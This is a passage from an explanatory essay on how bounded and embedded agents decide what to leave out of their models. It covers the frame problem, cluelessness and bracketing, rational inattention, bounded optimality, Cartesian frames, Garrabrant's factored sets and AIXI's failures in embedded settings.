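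Kim also argues that no small world we can grasp captures everything relevant, because we can always find a further detail that would change some probability or utility. This seems right, but a bounded agent that only has to choose can leave out details that don't change which option is best. If the Maldives had been worth 1 unit to Carl, investing would still have been better after he considered the weather, even though its value fell from 6 to 3.6.

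### Evaluating only part of an option

Even within one world, the agent may not need to evaluate everything. Weirich, in *Models of Decision Making*, argues that an option has *separable* parts, meaning that we can tell what difference one part makes to the option's value without knowing what happens in the others. We can divide an option by time, by region of space and time, or by what it causes. If two options share a past that is separable from the future, comparing only their futures gives the same ranking. The value of the past cancels, just as the value of the tails worlds did when the choice on heads made no difference to them.

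Separability is about value, so a choice that has no causal effect on something may still not be separable from it, as the free bet on the hidden coin showed. For example, a guest who chooses the wine for a dinner does not affect whether the cook serves fish or beef, but the guest can ignore the food only if the same wine is better with both dishes.

Weirich bases the value of an option on *basic intrinsic attitudes*, such as desires and aversions that do not derive from other desires and aversions. This helps prevent double counting. For example, a person who wants money only to pay for a holiday should count the holiday but not the money. The agent also has less to evaluate, since it can leave out any part of the world about which it has no basic attitude. But a part with no value of its own can still matter through its effects, so the agent has to know roughly what causes what.

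### What an action leaves unchanged

Researchers in artificial intelligence met a version of this difficulty when they tried to write down what actions do. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes (1969) called it the *frame problem*. In its original form, this is the problem of stating the effects of actions in logic without also having to state everything they do not affect.

Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with a red object in a house. A planner knows two rules:

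- after you paint an object a colour, it has that colour
- after you move an object to a place, it is in that place.

The planner paints the object blue and then moves it to the garden. We would conclude that the object in the garden is blue, but the two rules imply only that it is in the garden, because neither excludes the possibility that moving it changed its colour.

We could add a rule that moving an object doesn't change its colour, and another that painting it doesn't change its position. Such rules are called *frame axioms*. Most actions don't change most properties, so we would need a frame axiom for nearly every pair of an action and a property. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that is nearly 100,000 rules.

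A default called the *common sense law of inertia* can replace them. The planner assumes that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. If each action changes three properties, 300 statements are now enough, and the planner can conclude that the object in the garden is blue.

This default doesn't fit classical logic, in which adding a premise never removes a conclusion. If we later learn that the planner moved the object into a pot of red paint, we should withdraw the conclusion that the object is still blue. Researchers therefore developed *non-monotonic* logics, in which new information can cancel old conclusions. *Circumscription As A Solution to the Frame Problem* (1985) proposes to formalise the law of inertia by minimising the differences between how things are before and after an event.

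Only minimising change can give the wrong answer, as in the *Yale shooting problem*. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at a person. We expect the gun to stay loaded during the wait and the shot to kill the person. In another possible story, the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and the person survives. Each story contains one departure from inertia, so minimising such departures does not favour the first. Later methods avoid this error, and the Stanford Encyclopedia describes the logical problem as more or less solved.

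The default saves the planner from listing non-effects, but someone still has to list the effects. Suppose a robot takes a cup with a spoon in it from a cupboard. If the robot updates only its belief about the cup's position, it will have a false belief about where the spoon is. It could avoid such errors by checking every belief after every movement, but this would take far too long if it had many beliefs.

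Which facts are relevant to the robot depends on its task. If it is making tea, it matters that it can now fill the cup, and if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that it can now reach the shelf under the cup. To check only what is relevant, the robot would therefore have to recognise its task, and a rule for doing that would need its own rule about which features of the situation to look at. The philosopher Jerry Fodor compared the difficulty to Hamlet's problem of "when to stop thinking".

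Fodor also questioned whether most things stay the same when an agent acts. He defined a particle as a *fridgeon* at any time when his fridge is switched on. Turning off the fridge then changes a property of every particle in the universe. We can state this effect in one line, so it causes no trouble for the logic, but the example shows that inertia is a good default only for some ways of describing the world. The choice of factors mattered in the same way in the small game with the consolation prize.

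### Links that are weak but not absent

An omission can also be safe only for a while. The economists Herbert Simon and Albert Ando studied *nearly decomposable* systems, whose parts form groups that are strongly linked internally and weakly linked to each other. Over a short period, each group behaves almost as if the others did not exist. Over a longer period, the weak links matter, but the details inside each group matter less.

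We can see this in a building with two rooms. The halves of the warm room start at 30 and 20 degrees, and the halves of the cool room start at 14 and 12. The difference between the halves of each room shrinks by 50 per cent every minute, while the difference between the rooms' average temperatures shrinks by only 1 per cent, because a thick wall separates them. No heat enters or leaves the building. Someone who ignores the heat passing through the wall predicts that the warm room will stay at an average of 25 degrees.

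| Time | Difference between the halves of the warm room | Actual average of the warm room | Error from ignoring the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 5 | 24.94 | 0.06 |
| 10 minutes | 0.01 | 24.43 | 0.57 |
| 1 hour | almost 0 | 22.28 | 2.72 |
| 5 hours | almost 0 | 19.29 | 5.71 |

A person deciding where to sit for the next minute should consider which half of the room is warmer and can ignore the other room. A person deciding how to heat the building overnight should consider both rooms and treat each as having a single temperature. Each model leaves out something the other needs, so neither is simply a rougher version of the other.

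To justify ignoring a link, the agent therefore has to know both the rate at which its influence passes through the link and how long its decision will matter.

### Do remote consequences fade?

In the two rooms, the effect of opening a window for a minute would spread out and become hard to notice. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart supposed that the consequences of most acts fade this way, like ripples on a pond. If he was right, a *consequentialist*, who judges acts by their consequences, can usually consider only the near future.

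James Lenman objected that even trivial acts can have vast, unforeseeable effects, largely because they can change who will be born. If someone holds a door open for a stranger, the stranger might get home slightly later and conceive a different child. That child or any of their descendants might start a war or cure a disease. Such effects can grow with time as the descendants affect other people's lives.

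Hilary Greaves replied that many of these effects cancel in expectation. We have no more reason to think that holding the door will lead to a war than that letting it close will, and the same goes for other terrible results. The remote future then adds the same amount to the expected utility of both options, so it can be left out of the comparison. Holding the door may still change nearly everything about the distant future, so it has "no effect" only in the sense that it doesn't change that future's expected value.

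Greaves did not think that all remote effects cancel in this way. Sometimes we have definite reasons to expect both good and bad effects, and don't know how to weigh them. Mogensen (2020), in *Maximal Cluelessness*, argues that this threatens many of the priorities of effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. He compares a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets that save children's lives, with one to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. Saving lives could increase the population, which might speed up technological progress, but might also deplete resources or cause political instability.

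The usual way to represent this kind of uncertainty is with a set of probabilities instead of one. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) assigns numbers to the example. The nets are worth 10 units to the child they save, and the wish is worth 1 unit to the child who receives it. Future people get −100 if humanity depletes its resources and 50 if it does not. The probability of depletion is 0.3 after a donation to Make-A-Wish, and could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8 after a donation for nets. The paper starts this range at 0.3, but we start it at 0.2 so that the nets could also help future people.

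The donation to Make-A-Wish has an expected value of 1 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 6. If p is the probability of depletion after a donation for nets, that donation has an expected value of 60 − 150p, which lies between −60 and 30. It is better than the Make-A-Wish donation if p is below 0.36 and worse if p is above 0.36. An agent that has no reason to prefer one value of p to another therefore cannot say which donation is better. Under the *maximality rule*, an option is forbidden only if some other option is better on every probability in the set, so the agent may choose either donation.

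### Setting aside what one cannot judge

Many people would still say that the agent should save the child, because that is the part of the decision it understands. Kollin and colleagues try to make this intuition precise with two rules for *bracketing*, or setting aside, the effects that leave the agent clueless.

In *bottom-up* bracketing, the agent looks at one beneficiary at a time. It drops everyone for whom it can't tell which option is better and adds up the effects on the rest. Here it drops the future people and prefers the nets by 10 to 1. In *top-down* bracketing, the agent looks for the largest groups of beneficiaries for which it can compare the options. It prefers an option that is better for at least one of these groups and worse for none. The only such group contains the two children, so the agent again prefers the nets.

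Both rules ignore a dependence without assuming that it is small. In the example, choosing the nets could leave future people up to 75 units worse off in expectation, compared with a gain of 9 for the two children together. The bound on the loss from ignoring dependence is therefore too large to justify the rules. Their justification has to be that an effect of unknown direction gives no reason for or against an option.

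The bottom-up rule can go wrong even when the overall answer is obvious. Suppose Ann, Bo and Cy receive the following amounts, and the agent has no idea how likely rain is:

| | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | Ann 1, Bo 10, Cy 0 | Ann 1, Bo 0, Cy 10 |
| Option B | Ann 0, Bo 0, Cy 20 | Ann 0, Bo 20, Cy 0 |

Option B gives a total of 20 whatever the weather, and option A gives 11. But the agent can't tell which option is better for Bo, or which is better for Cy, so under the bottom-up rule it leaves them both out and picks A, which is better for Ann. It would count all three people and pick B under the top-down rule, which is the main reason Kollin and colleagues prefer that rule.

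Either rule can rank three options in a circle. Suppose there are only two people, and the weather is again completely uncertain:

| | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | Ann 2, Bo 2 | Ann 2, Bo 10 |
| Option B | Ann 1, Bo 20 | Ann 1, Bo 2 |
| Option C | Ann 0, Bo 10 | Ann 0, Bo 20 |

The agent can't tell whether A or B is better for Bo, so it prefers A, which is better for Ann. It prefers B to C for the same reason. But C is better for Bo than A in any weather, by enough to outweigh Ann's loss, so the agent prefers C to A.

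Circular preferences can lead an agent to swap what it has for something worse. Suppose it has A and can immediately swap it for a slightly worse version, A−. If it declines, it can swap A for B, and if it declines that too, it can swap A for C. It foresees that it would take C at the last step, so it would take B at the second. It prefers A− to B, so it accepts A− at once, although it could have kept A.

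Kollin and colleagues respond by having the agent discard any plan that is worse overall, on every probability, than another available plan before it brackets. In this example, the agent discards A and A− because it could get C, then chooses B from the remaining options, B and C. It no longer gives up value for nothing, but it has to choose B over A− even though it ranks A− above B. They also suspect that their method may sometimes fail to recommend gathering information that would make the agent less clueless.

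Brian Hedden has objected to the reasoning behind rules of this kind. He argues that when we cannot tell which option is better for future people, the reasons concerning them are not exactly balanced, so a small reason concerning someone else need not decide the choice. Kollin and colleagues answer that this objection assumes a particular view of how reasons combine. They are right, but their own view then needs other support, and they rely mainly on how well it fits common sense in cases such as the donation.

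The result also depends on how we divide the beneficiaries. Suppose we sort the effects of the donations by country, and the people who would suffer from depletion live in the same country as the child the nets would save. We can't tell which donation is better for that country as a whole. Both rules then set the country aside, along with the saved child, and recommend Make-A-Wish because of the 1 unit that remains. Kollin and colleagues require a sufficiently fine division, which would exclude sorting by country. They suggest dividing by person, by short episodes in a person's life or by regions of space and time. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) develops the version that starts from individual people.

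Bracketing would usually favour helping people now over trying to improve the distant future, because we tend to know more about the near effects. Some philosophers think that a few events, such as human extinction, would fix the long-run future so firmly that we can judge their value after all. Kollin and colleagues reply that we may still be clueless about whether our actions make such events more likely. Reducing nuclear arsenals, for example, could weaken deterrence and lead to a first strike. A comment on the forum post *Bracketing cluelessness* points out that nearer effects can also have complex causes we are unaware of. If so, the agent may have to set aside more than the distant future, and could be left with little to base a decision on.

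### The cost of deciding what to leave out

All these methods require the agent to learn something about what it leaves out. Carl needs to know the average value of an Everest trip, Weirich's agent needs to know which parts are separable, and a donor who brackets needs to know for whom the effects are unclear. Learning this takes effort, and so does deciding whether to learn it, so an agent that has to justify each step with another calculation will never act.

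The economist Xavier Gabaix treats attention as something the agent pays for. We can illustrate his approach with a baker who has to decide how many loaves to bake. Demand depends on the day of the week, the weather and whether there is a football match. Ignoring these influences costs the baker 100, 25 and 1 units respectively, on average. Let m be the share of the full adjustment that the baker makes for an influence, and suppose that this reduces the loss L from ignoring it to (1 − m)²L but costs 20m in effort. The total is lowest at

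m = 1 − 10/L

if L is more than 10, and at m = 0 otherwise. The baker should make 90 per cent of the adjustment for the day of the week, 60 per cent of the adjustment for the weather, and none for the match.

The baker ignores the match completely, even though it affects demand, because the first bit of attention takes as much effort as any other, and for a weak influence that effort outweighs the benefit. If the effort were 20m² instead, the first bit would take almost none, and the baker would give a little attention to everything. Whether attention is *sparse* therefore depends on how effort increases with attention. The formula also takes the losses of 100, 25 and 1 as given and does not count the effort of estimating them.

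Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian's concept of *bounded optimality* avoids this regress by evaluating the agent's whole program instead of each decision. A program is bounded optimal if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better, on average, in the environments the agent will face. This comparison already takes into account the time each program spends thinking, so the program does not have to prove that it stopped thinking at the right moment.

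Suppose an agent plays many coin games, and in 5 per cent of them the payment on tails depends on what it would do on heads. Overlooking this costs it 1 unit, and a full check, which always finds the dependence, costs 0.1. There is also a quick test that costs 0.01. It raises an alarm in 80 per cent of the games with a dependence and 10 per cent of those without, and the agent then does a full check. The average costs per game are:

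| Program | Dependence in 5% of games | Dependence in 1% of games |
|---|---|---|
| Never check | 0.050 | 0.010 |
| Always check | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Use the quick test first | 0.034 | 0.023 |

The quick test is best if 5 per cent of the games have a dependence, but if only 1 per cent do, it is better to assume that there is none. So an agent can be right to ignore the tails worlds as a general policy, even though it will sometimes lose because of a dependence it could have found in time.

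Fodor complained that pointing to an agent's limits does not tell us where it should draw the line between what it considers and what it ignores. Bounded optimality puts the line wherever the best program draws it, but finding that program can be much harder than making any one decision. A designer may be able to find it once and use it for thousands of decisions. The designer then has to know how often the agent's choice affects the worlds it ignores, and notice if that changes. A program that never checks for such effects may not help, because it can lose the prize on tails without detecting the cause.

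## What changes when the agent is part of the world it reasons about?

A bounded agent leaves things out of its model because it is small. An embedded agent also has the difficulty that the reasoning behind its choice is part of the world. Somebody may be able to copy or predict that reasoning, and its causes may also influence other things the agent cares about. The agent then has less reason to treat its choice as a separate factor, the way we did in the game with the consolation prize.

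### An agent outside its environment

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant contrast two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees it only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, so the game is a function that turns button presses into pictures. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself, because he isn't in any of them.

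Emmy is part of the world she is trying to improve, so she can't hold a complete model of it. She is made of the same material as everything else, so she can modify herself, and her parts can work against one another. The action she takes is another fact about that world.

AIXI, a theoretical model by Marcus Hutter, describes an agent like Alexei. It considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, so it doesn't appear in any of the environments it considers.

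*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) formalizes the outside view. A *Cartesian frame* consists of a set of acts, a set of states of the environment, and a rule that assigns a possible world to each pair of an act and a state. In one example, a driver can take the seaside road or the highway, and the weather can be rainy, cloudy or sunny, so the frame has six cells, one for each pair of road and weather.

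Because every pair of an act and a state is assigned a world, every act must be compatible with every state. This is reasonable for the driver, whose route is unrelated to the weather. But a frame for Newcomb's problem has a cell for taking both boxes and finding the opaque one full, even if the predictor never makes a mistake. The payments in all four cells are correct, but the frame doesn't show that two of the cells never occur with such a predictor.

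Within any one frame, the agent and its environment are completely separate, but the boundary between them can differ from frame to frame. A company can be the agent in one frame, while its sales department is the agent in another. An agent that has made a commitment counts as a *subagent* of its earlier self, with fewer options.

Garrabrant came to find this unsatisfying. He told Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, that the function from acts and states to worlds seemed to derive from something else, although the theory treated it as basic. Combining acts with states also assumes that one can change either without changing the other, and asking what conditions make that possible led him to orthogonality. A factored set with two factors is in effect a Cartesian frame that doesn't specify which factor is the agent. But since a factored set can have many more factors, it can also represent an agent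 whose choice shares some history with the environment.

### When someone else runs the same reasoning

Suppose two robots with the same program and the same experiences play the earlier prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 units if both cooperate and 1 if both compete. If only one competes, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If we treat one robot as the agent, the other's move is a state of the environment, and competing is better in both states. If we treat the two robots together as the agent, there is only one state and there are two acts: both cooperate, which gives each robot 3 units, or both compete, which gives each 1.

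Both are valid frames, so the definition doesn't determine which to use. A factored set gives a reason to doubt the first frame. If the program's output is a factor, each robot's move has that factor in its history, so the moves are not orthogonal.

This kind of dependence can arise without an exact copy or an infallible predictor. In a game from *Embedded Agency*, Alice receives a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she can choose to show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob does best by stating his probability honestly. He can't see Alice, but he is good at working out how she thinks.

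| Alice's policy | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a low card, hide a high one | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Hide both | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.25 |

If Alice has a low card and ignores the worlds where it is high, she shows it and loses nothing. But if she is the kind of player who shows low cards, Bob will infer that a hidden card is high. Her choice with a low card therefore affects what she loses with a high one, which violates the second condition of Definition 46. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the game is equivalent to counterfactual mugging. Bob takes Omega's place, but he only has to understand Alice fairly well.

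When people reason alike, the similarity is usually only partial. In a later post, Garrabrant considers a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent whose psychology is similar to his. He does some of his thinking with a part of his mind that the opponent shares, and some with methods of his own, so the opponent's move depends only partly on Garrabrant's calculation.

Suppose both players start from the same argument, which is equally likely to favour cooperating or competing. Each player's private response is to follow the argument with probability 0.8, cooperate regardless with probability 0.1, or compete regardless with probability 0.1. The factors are the argument and the two private responses. The history of each player's move contains the argument and that player's own private response, so the two histories share the argument.

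A player who cooperates can conclude that the argument probably favoured cooperating, so the other player will cooperate with probability 0.82. A player who competes puts that probability at 0.18. Under evidential theory, the expected value is therefore 2.46 for cooperating and 1.72 for competing. Under causal theory, the argument is equally likely to favour either action whatever the player chooses, so the other player is equally likely to cooperate or compete. The expected value is then 1.5 for cooperating and 3 for competing.

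### Options that are specific enough

Garrabrant thinks the two theories disagree here because "I cooperate" is too vague. It covers both a player who was persuaded by the argument and one who would have cooperated anyway, and these players should expect different things of their opponent. He compares such an option to an image with a lower resolution than the screen, because there is no single best way to display that image.

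He calls an option *counterfactable* if it *screens off* its own history from everything the agent cares about, meaning that once we know the agent took the option, learning more about the factors in its history gives us no further information about those things. Formally, those factors must be orthogonal to the partition W within the worlds where the agent takes the option.

In the game with the consolation prize, the choice was a factor of its own, so "buy" and "refuse" were both counterfactable. "I cooperate" is not, because we would still want to know what the argument favoured. We can divide the player's possibilities into four options that are:

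| Option | Probability that the other player cooperates | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| The argument favours cooperating, and the player follows it | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| The argument favours competing, and the player follows it | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| Cooperate whatever the argument favours | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Compete whatever the argument favours | 0.5 | 3.0 |

Causal and evidential theory give each of these options the same value, provided the first two include how the argument turns out. The theories differ in how they make "I cooperate" more specific. Evidential theory averages over the complete histories that lead to cooperation, weighting each by its probability given that the player cooperates. Causal theory uses the third row of the table, in which the player's move no longer depends on the argument.

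Garrabrant claims that if all of an agent's options are counterfactable, updateless versions of causal and evidential decision theory make the same choice wherever both apply. He warns that the post is more speculative than his main work on factored sets, leaves out some proofs, and contains definitions he may come to regret. The agents in the post make no observations, so the claim doesn't cover an agent that has seen heads and updated.

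Even if the claim is correct, what the player should do depends on whether the shared argument is over. If the player's present thinking *is* that argument, the choice is between the first two rows, and the player should cooperate. If only the private response remains, the choice is between the last two, and the player should compete. Garrabrant expects most real decisions to lie between these cases, and he rejects both standard theories because each goes to an extreme. He thinks the agent has to examine how its own decision process works, but he gives no procedure for doing so.

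A causal theorist could object that a player can't choose the result of a finished argument, so the first two rows aren't options. The theories would then disagree about which options an agent has, rather than about how to value them.

Counterfactable options may also be impractically detailed. A commenter on Garrabrant's post asked about a snowstorm in Vermont that didn't happen. To suppose that it did, we would have to change the previous day's weather, then the weather the day before that. Since nearly everything on Earth can influence nearly everything else within a short time, a counterfactable event might have to specify the state of the whole planet.

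Garrabrant gave three answers. First, an agent that updates can condition on what has already happened, which makes the relevant histories much smaller. Second, a coarser model of the world also makes them smaller. Third, an option can be counterfactable to a degree, since we can add details to it until it approximately screens off its history. The third answer seems the most useful for a bounded agent, but it needs a measure of approximation that his definition doesn't provide.

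### Can an agent predict its own choice?

An embedded agent can reason about itself as it would about anything else, so it may try to predict what it will do. Levi thought such prediction was impossible during deliberation, but Joyce disagreed.

One consideration in Levi's favour is that we can't use bets to measure an agent's predictions of its own choices, as we can with its predictions of other events. Suppose an agent values tea at 2 units and coffee at 1, and we offer it a bet that pays 5 units if it takes coffee. The agent should accept the bet and take coffee. The price it would pay for the bet therefore shows what it would do once it had the bet, not how likely it thought it was to take coffee before the offer.

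Joyce's side can reply that an agent may have a belief that bets can't measure. Someone choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill usually knows they will take the $10, and this doesn't stop them from choosing it. Demski and Garrabrant add that an agent may be unable to avoid knowing what it will choose. Standard probability theory gives probability 1 to every logical truth, so an ideal reasoner that knows its own program also knows what the program will do.

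An agent that assumes orthogonality doesn't have to settle this dispute. It treats its acts as making no difference to the probabilities of the states, so it can compare its options without predicting which one it will take. Evidential theory requires those predictions in our prisoner's dilemma, because the more often the player would cooperate regardless of the argument, the less cooperating suggests that the argument favoured it.

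An agent that knows its own act faces a different problem when it considers the alternatives. *Embedded Agency* illustrates this with the *five-and-ten problem*, in which an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and receives whichever it takes. The agent is a program that knows its own code and the code of its world. It searches for proofs about the outcome of each choice. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 leads to more money than taking the $10, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

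Suppose there were a proof that the agent gets $5 if it takes the $5 and nothing if it takes the $10.

1. The agent would find the proof and take the $5.
2. The first half of the statement would then be true, because the agent would get $5.
3. The second half would also be true, because in classical logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false, and the agent would not take the $10.

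So the statement would be true if it had a proof, and the agent can prove this. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, whenever a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, it can prove the statement itself. So if the agent searches for long enough, it finds a proof and takes the $5.

The agent's conclusions are all true, but it wrongly treats a statement about an option it won't take as a description of what that option would bring about. The mistake is obvious from outside because whoever sets up the problem has already divided it into an agent and a world with a gap where the agent goes, a division the agent would have to make itself.

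Making the agent slightly uncertain about what it will do is often not enough. Suppose it is nearly sure to take the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It may then avoid the right path because it associates going right with being damaged, even though the damage is unrelated to what is down the path.

An agent could instead occasionally try each option at random, at moments it can't foresee, but it would learn only what happens when it acts unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a job as a security guard whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. A single random theft might go unpunished because nobody could have predicted it, but an applicant that planned to steal would not get the job. The learner in the repeated Newcomb's problem made the mistake of judging predictable choices by the results of random ones.

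### A prediction that comes before the decision

An agent's prediction of a decision's effects influences the decision, and the decision influences the effects. If we treat the prediction and the effects as the same thing, we get a loop where the effects of a decision help to cause it. Pearl's causal diagrams don't allow loops.

Garrabrant suggests that the prediction is a coarser description of what later happens. In a factored set, a coarser description is never later than a more detailed one, because anything that determines the detailed description also determines the coarser one. The prediction can therefore come before the decision, and the decision before its detailed effects.

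Suppose a hiker picks up one of two maps, one to a lake and one to a summit, and always reaches the place on the map she picked. Her arrival time depends on her energy, which affects how fast she walks, and on the weather.

| Question | History |
|---|---|
| Where does she expect to arrive? | map |
| Which route and pace does she choose? | map, energy |
| Where and when does she arrive? | map, energy, weather |

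Each history contains the one above it, so the three come in that order, without a loop. Her expectation is also a coarse description of the outcome, since it includes the place but not the time.

Causal diagrams represent such relations badly because the detailed description fully determines the coarse one. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a set of numbers, their average, and a third quantity equal to the average plus some random noise. Once we know either the average or the individual numbers, learning the other doesn't help us predict the third quantity. No causal diagram can express both facts and also show that the third quantity depends on the numbers and their average.

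The example assumes the hiker never gets lost. If she does, her expectation still comes before her decision, but it is no longer just a less detailed description of where she arrives. Garrabrant acknowledged to Filan that the ordering he proposes does not strictly hold between a noisy prediction and what happens. Most real predictions are noisy, so his solution describes an ideal case.

Newcomb's problem doesn't need this solution. If the predictor is perfect, Garrabrant would use one variable for what the agent does, and that variable settles both how the boxes are filled and which ones the agent takes. This looks like a loop only because the prediction physically happens first. Abstraction becomes necessary if the agent can examine the predictor and learn its prediction. The agent can't contain a complete simulation of its own thinking, so any prediction it sees must leave something out.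 It could also decide to do the opposite of whatever it is told, and then nobody could tell it an accurate prediction.

### From exact to approximate independence

All these ideas treat two questions as either sharing a factor or not, whereas Garrabrant originally suggested an assumption that might be only approximately true. Garrabrant and colleagues keep the strict definition in their 2024 paper and also prove a stronger version of the fundamental theorem, under which two questions are orthogonal if they are independent in every distribution within some small region. An agent that knows the probabilities of its factors only roughly can therefore infer orthogonality if the questions are independent throughout the range it considers possible. But the theorem doesn't distinguish a very weak dependence from a strong one.

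*Natural Latents* (2025) does define an approximate condition, though for a different purpose. The paper concerns hidden variables that can be translated from one model of the world to another. Once we know such a variable, the parts of the system must be independent of each other, and we must be able to determine the variable from any single part. Temperature meets both conditions for widely separated portions of a gas in equilibrium. In the approximate version, at most ε of uncertainty about the variable may remain after we observe a single part. The paper measures this uncertainty by *entropy*, which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss.

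In our prisoner's dilemma, the two moves are independent given the shared argument, but knowing one move leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about which move the argument favoured, because each move matches the argument 90 per cent of the time. If each matched it 99 per cent of the time, 0.08 bits would remain.

However, measuring dependence in bits isn't enough for making decisions. If Omega is right 51 per cent of the time and agents are equally likely to be payers or refusers, its prediction carries about 0.0003 bits of information about what an agent would do, yet refusing costs $50 a game on average. If the prize were $1,000,000 instead of $10,000, the information would be the same but refusing would cost $9,950. A definition of approximate orthogonality for decisions would therefore have to include the stakes, as our bound on the loss did.

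Approximate independence can also arise from the structure of a problem. *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (2026), a paper on inferring causes from data, describes two quantities that share an unobserved cause. If a third quantity tracks that cause closely, the first two are approximately independent once we know the third.

Suppose our player gets a report, accurate 99 per cent of the time, of what the shared argument favoured. If the report is "cooperate", the other player will cooperate with probability 0.90 if our player does and 0.83 if not, a gap of 0.07 compared with 0.64 without the report. The moves still share a factor, but the player's own move now adds little evidence beyond the report, so evidential theory now recommends competing, as causal theory does.

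The second gap appeared in the exclusive-or example, where no factored set could represent all the independences among four equally likely worlds. Such a case may well arise when an agent knows nothing about two unrelated mathematical statements and gives each of the four combinations of true and false a probability of a quarter. Garrabrant expects such cases to be common in *logical induction*, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. A program's output is also a mathematical fact, so the gap affects how an embedded agent could reason about its copies.

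He suggested to Filan adding symmetries to a factored set, which would require certain factors to have the same probabilities as well as being independent. He thought this extension might help with embedded agency and that it was the one he was most likely to work on. But the fundamental theorem would not carry over directly, and he didn't know what would replace it.

*A Theory of Structural Independence* (Mayer, 2024) fills a different gap by extending the theory to infinitely many factors, where the original theorem can fail. Suppose someone tosses infinitely many coins, each with its own bias. "All heads" and "all tails" share every coin as a factor, yet they are independent because at least one of them has probability zero whatever the biases are. Mayer avoids such cases by fixing a reference distribution and ignoring anything to which it gives probability zero. This version could help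 with models of continuous time, but it still classifies two questions as either structurally independent or not.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) starts from AIXI instead and explains why it fails in a world that contains agents like itself. AIXI considers only environments whose probabilities a computer could approximate from below with ever better estimates, and AIXI's own behaviour is too complex to meet this condition. If the environment contains a second AIXI, the first therefore has no hypothesis that could represent the second correctly, however much it learns. This is a more basic failure than overlooking some weak dependence on its own reasoning.

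*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) studies an obvious repair called *joint AIXI*, which predicts its own actions together with its observations. Researchers had usually assumed this would fail, but apparently nobody had analysed it in detail. The paper reports both positive and negative results. Joint AIXI has to learn from experience how its actions relate to everything else, because it does not start from a product of acts and states. But it must assign probabilities to its own acts, and it chooses those acts by maximising expected reward instead of drawing them from its predictions. It can therefore be wrong about itself while predicting the rest of its world well.
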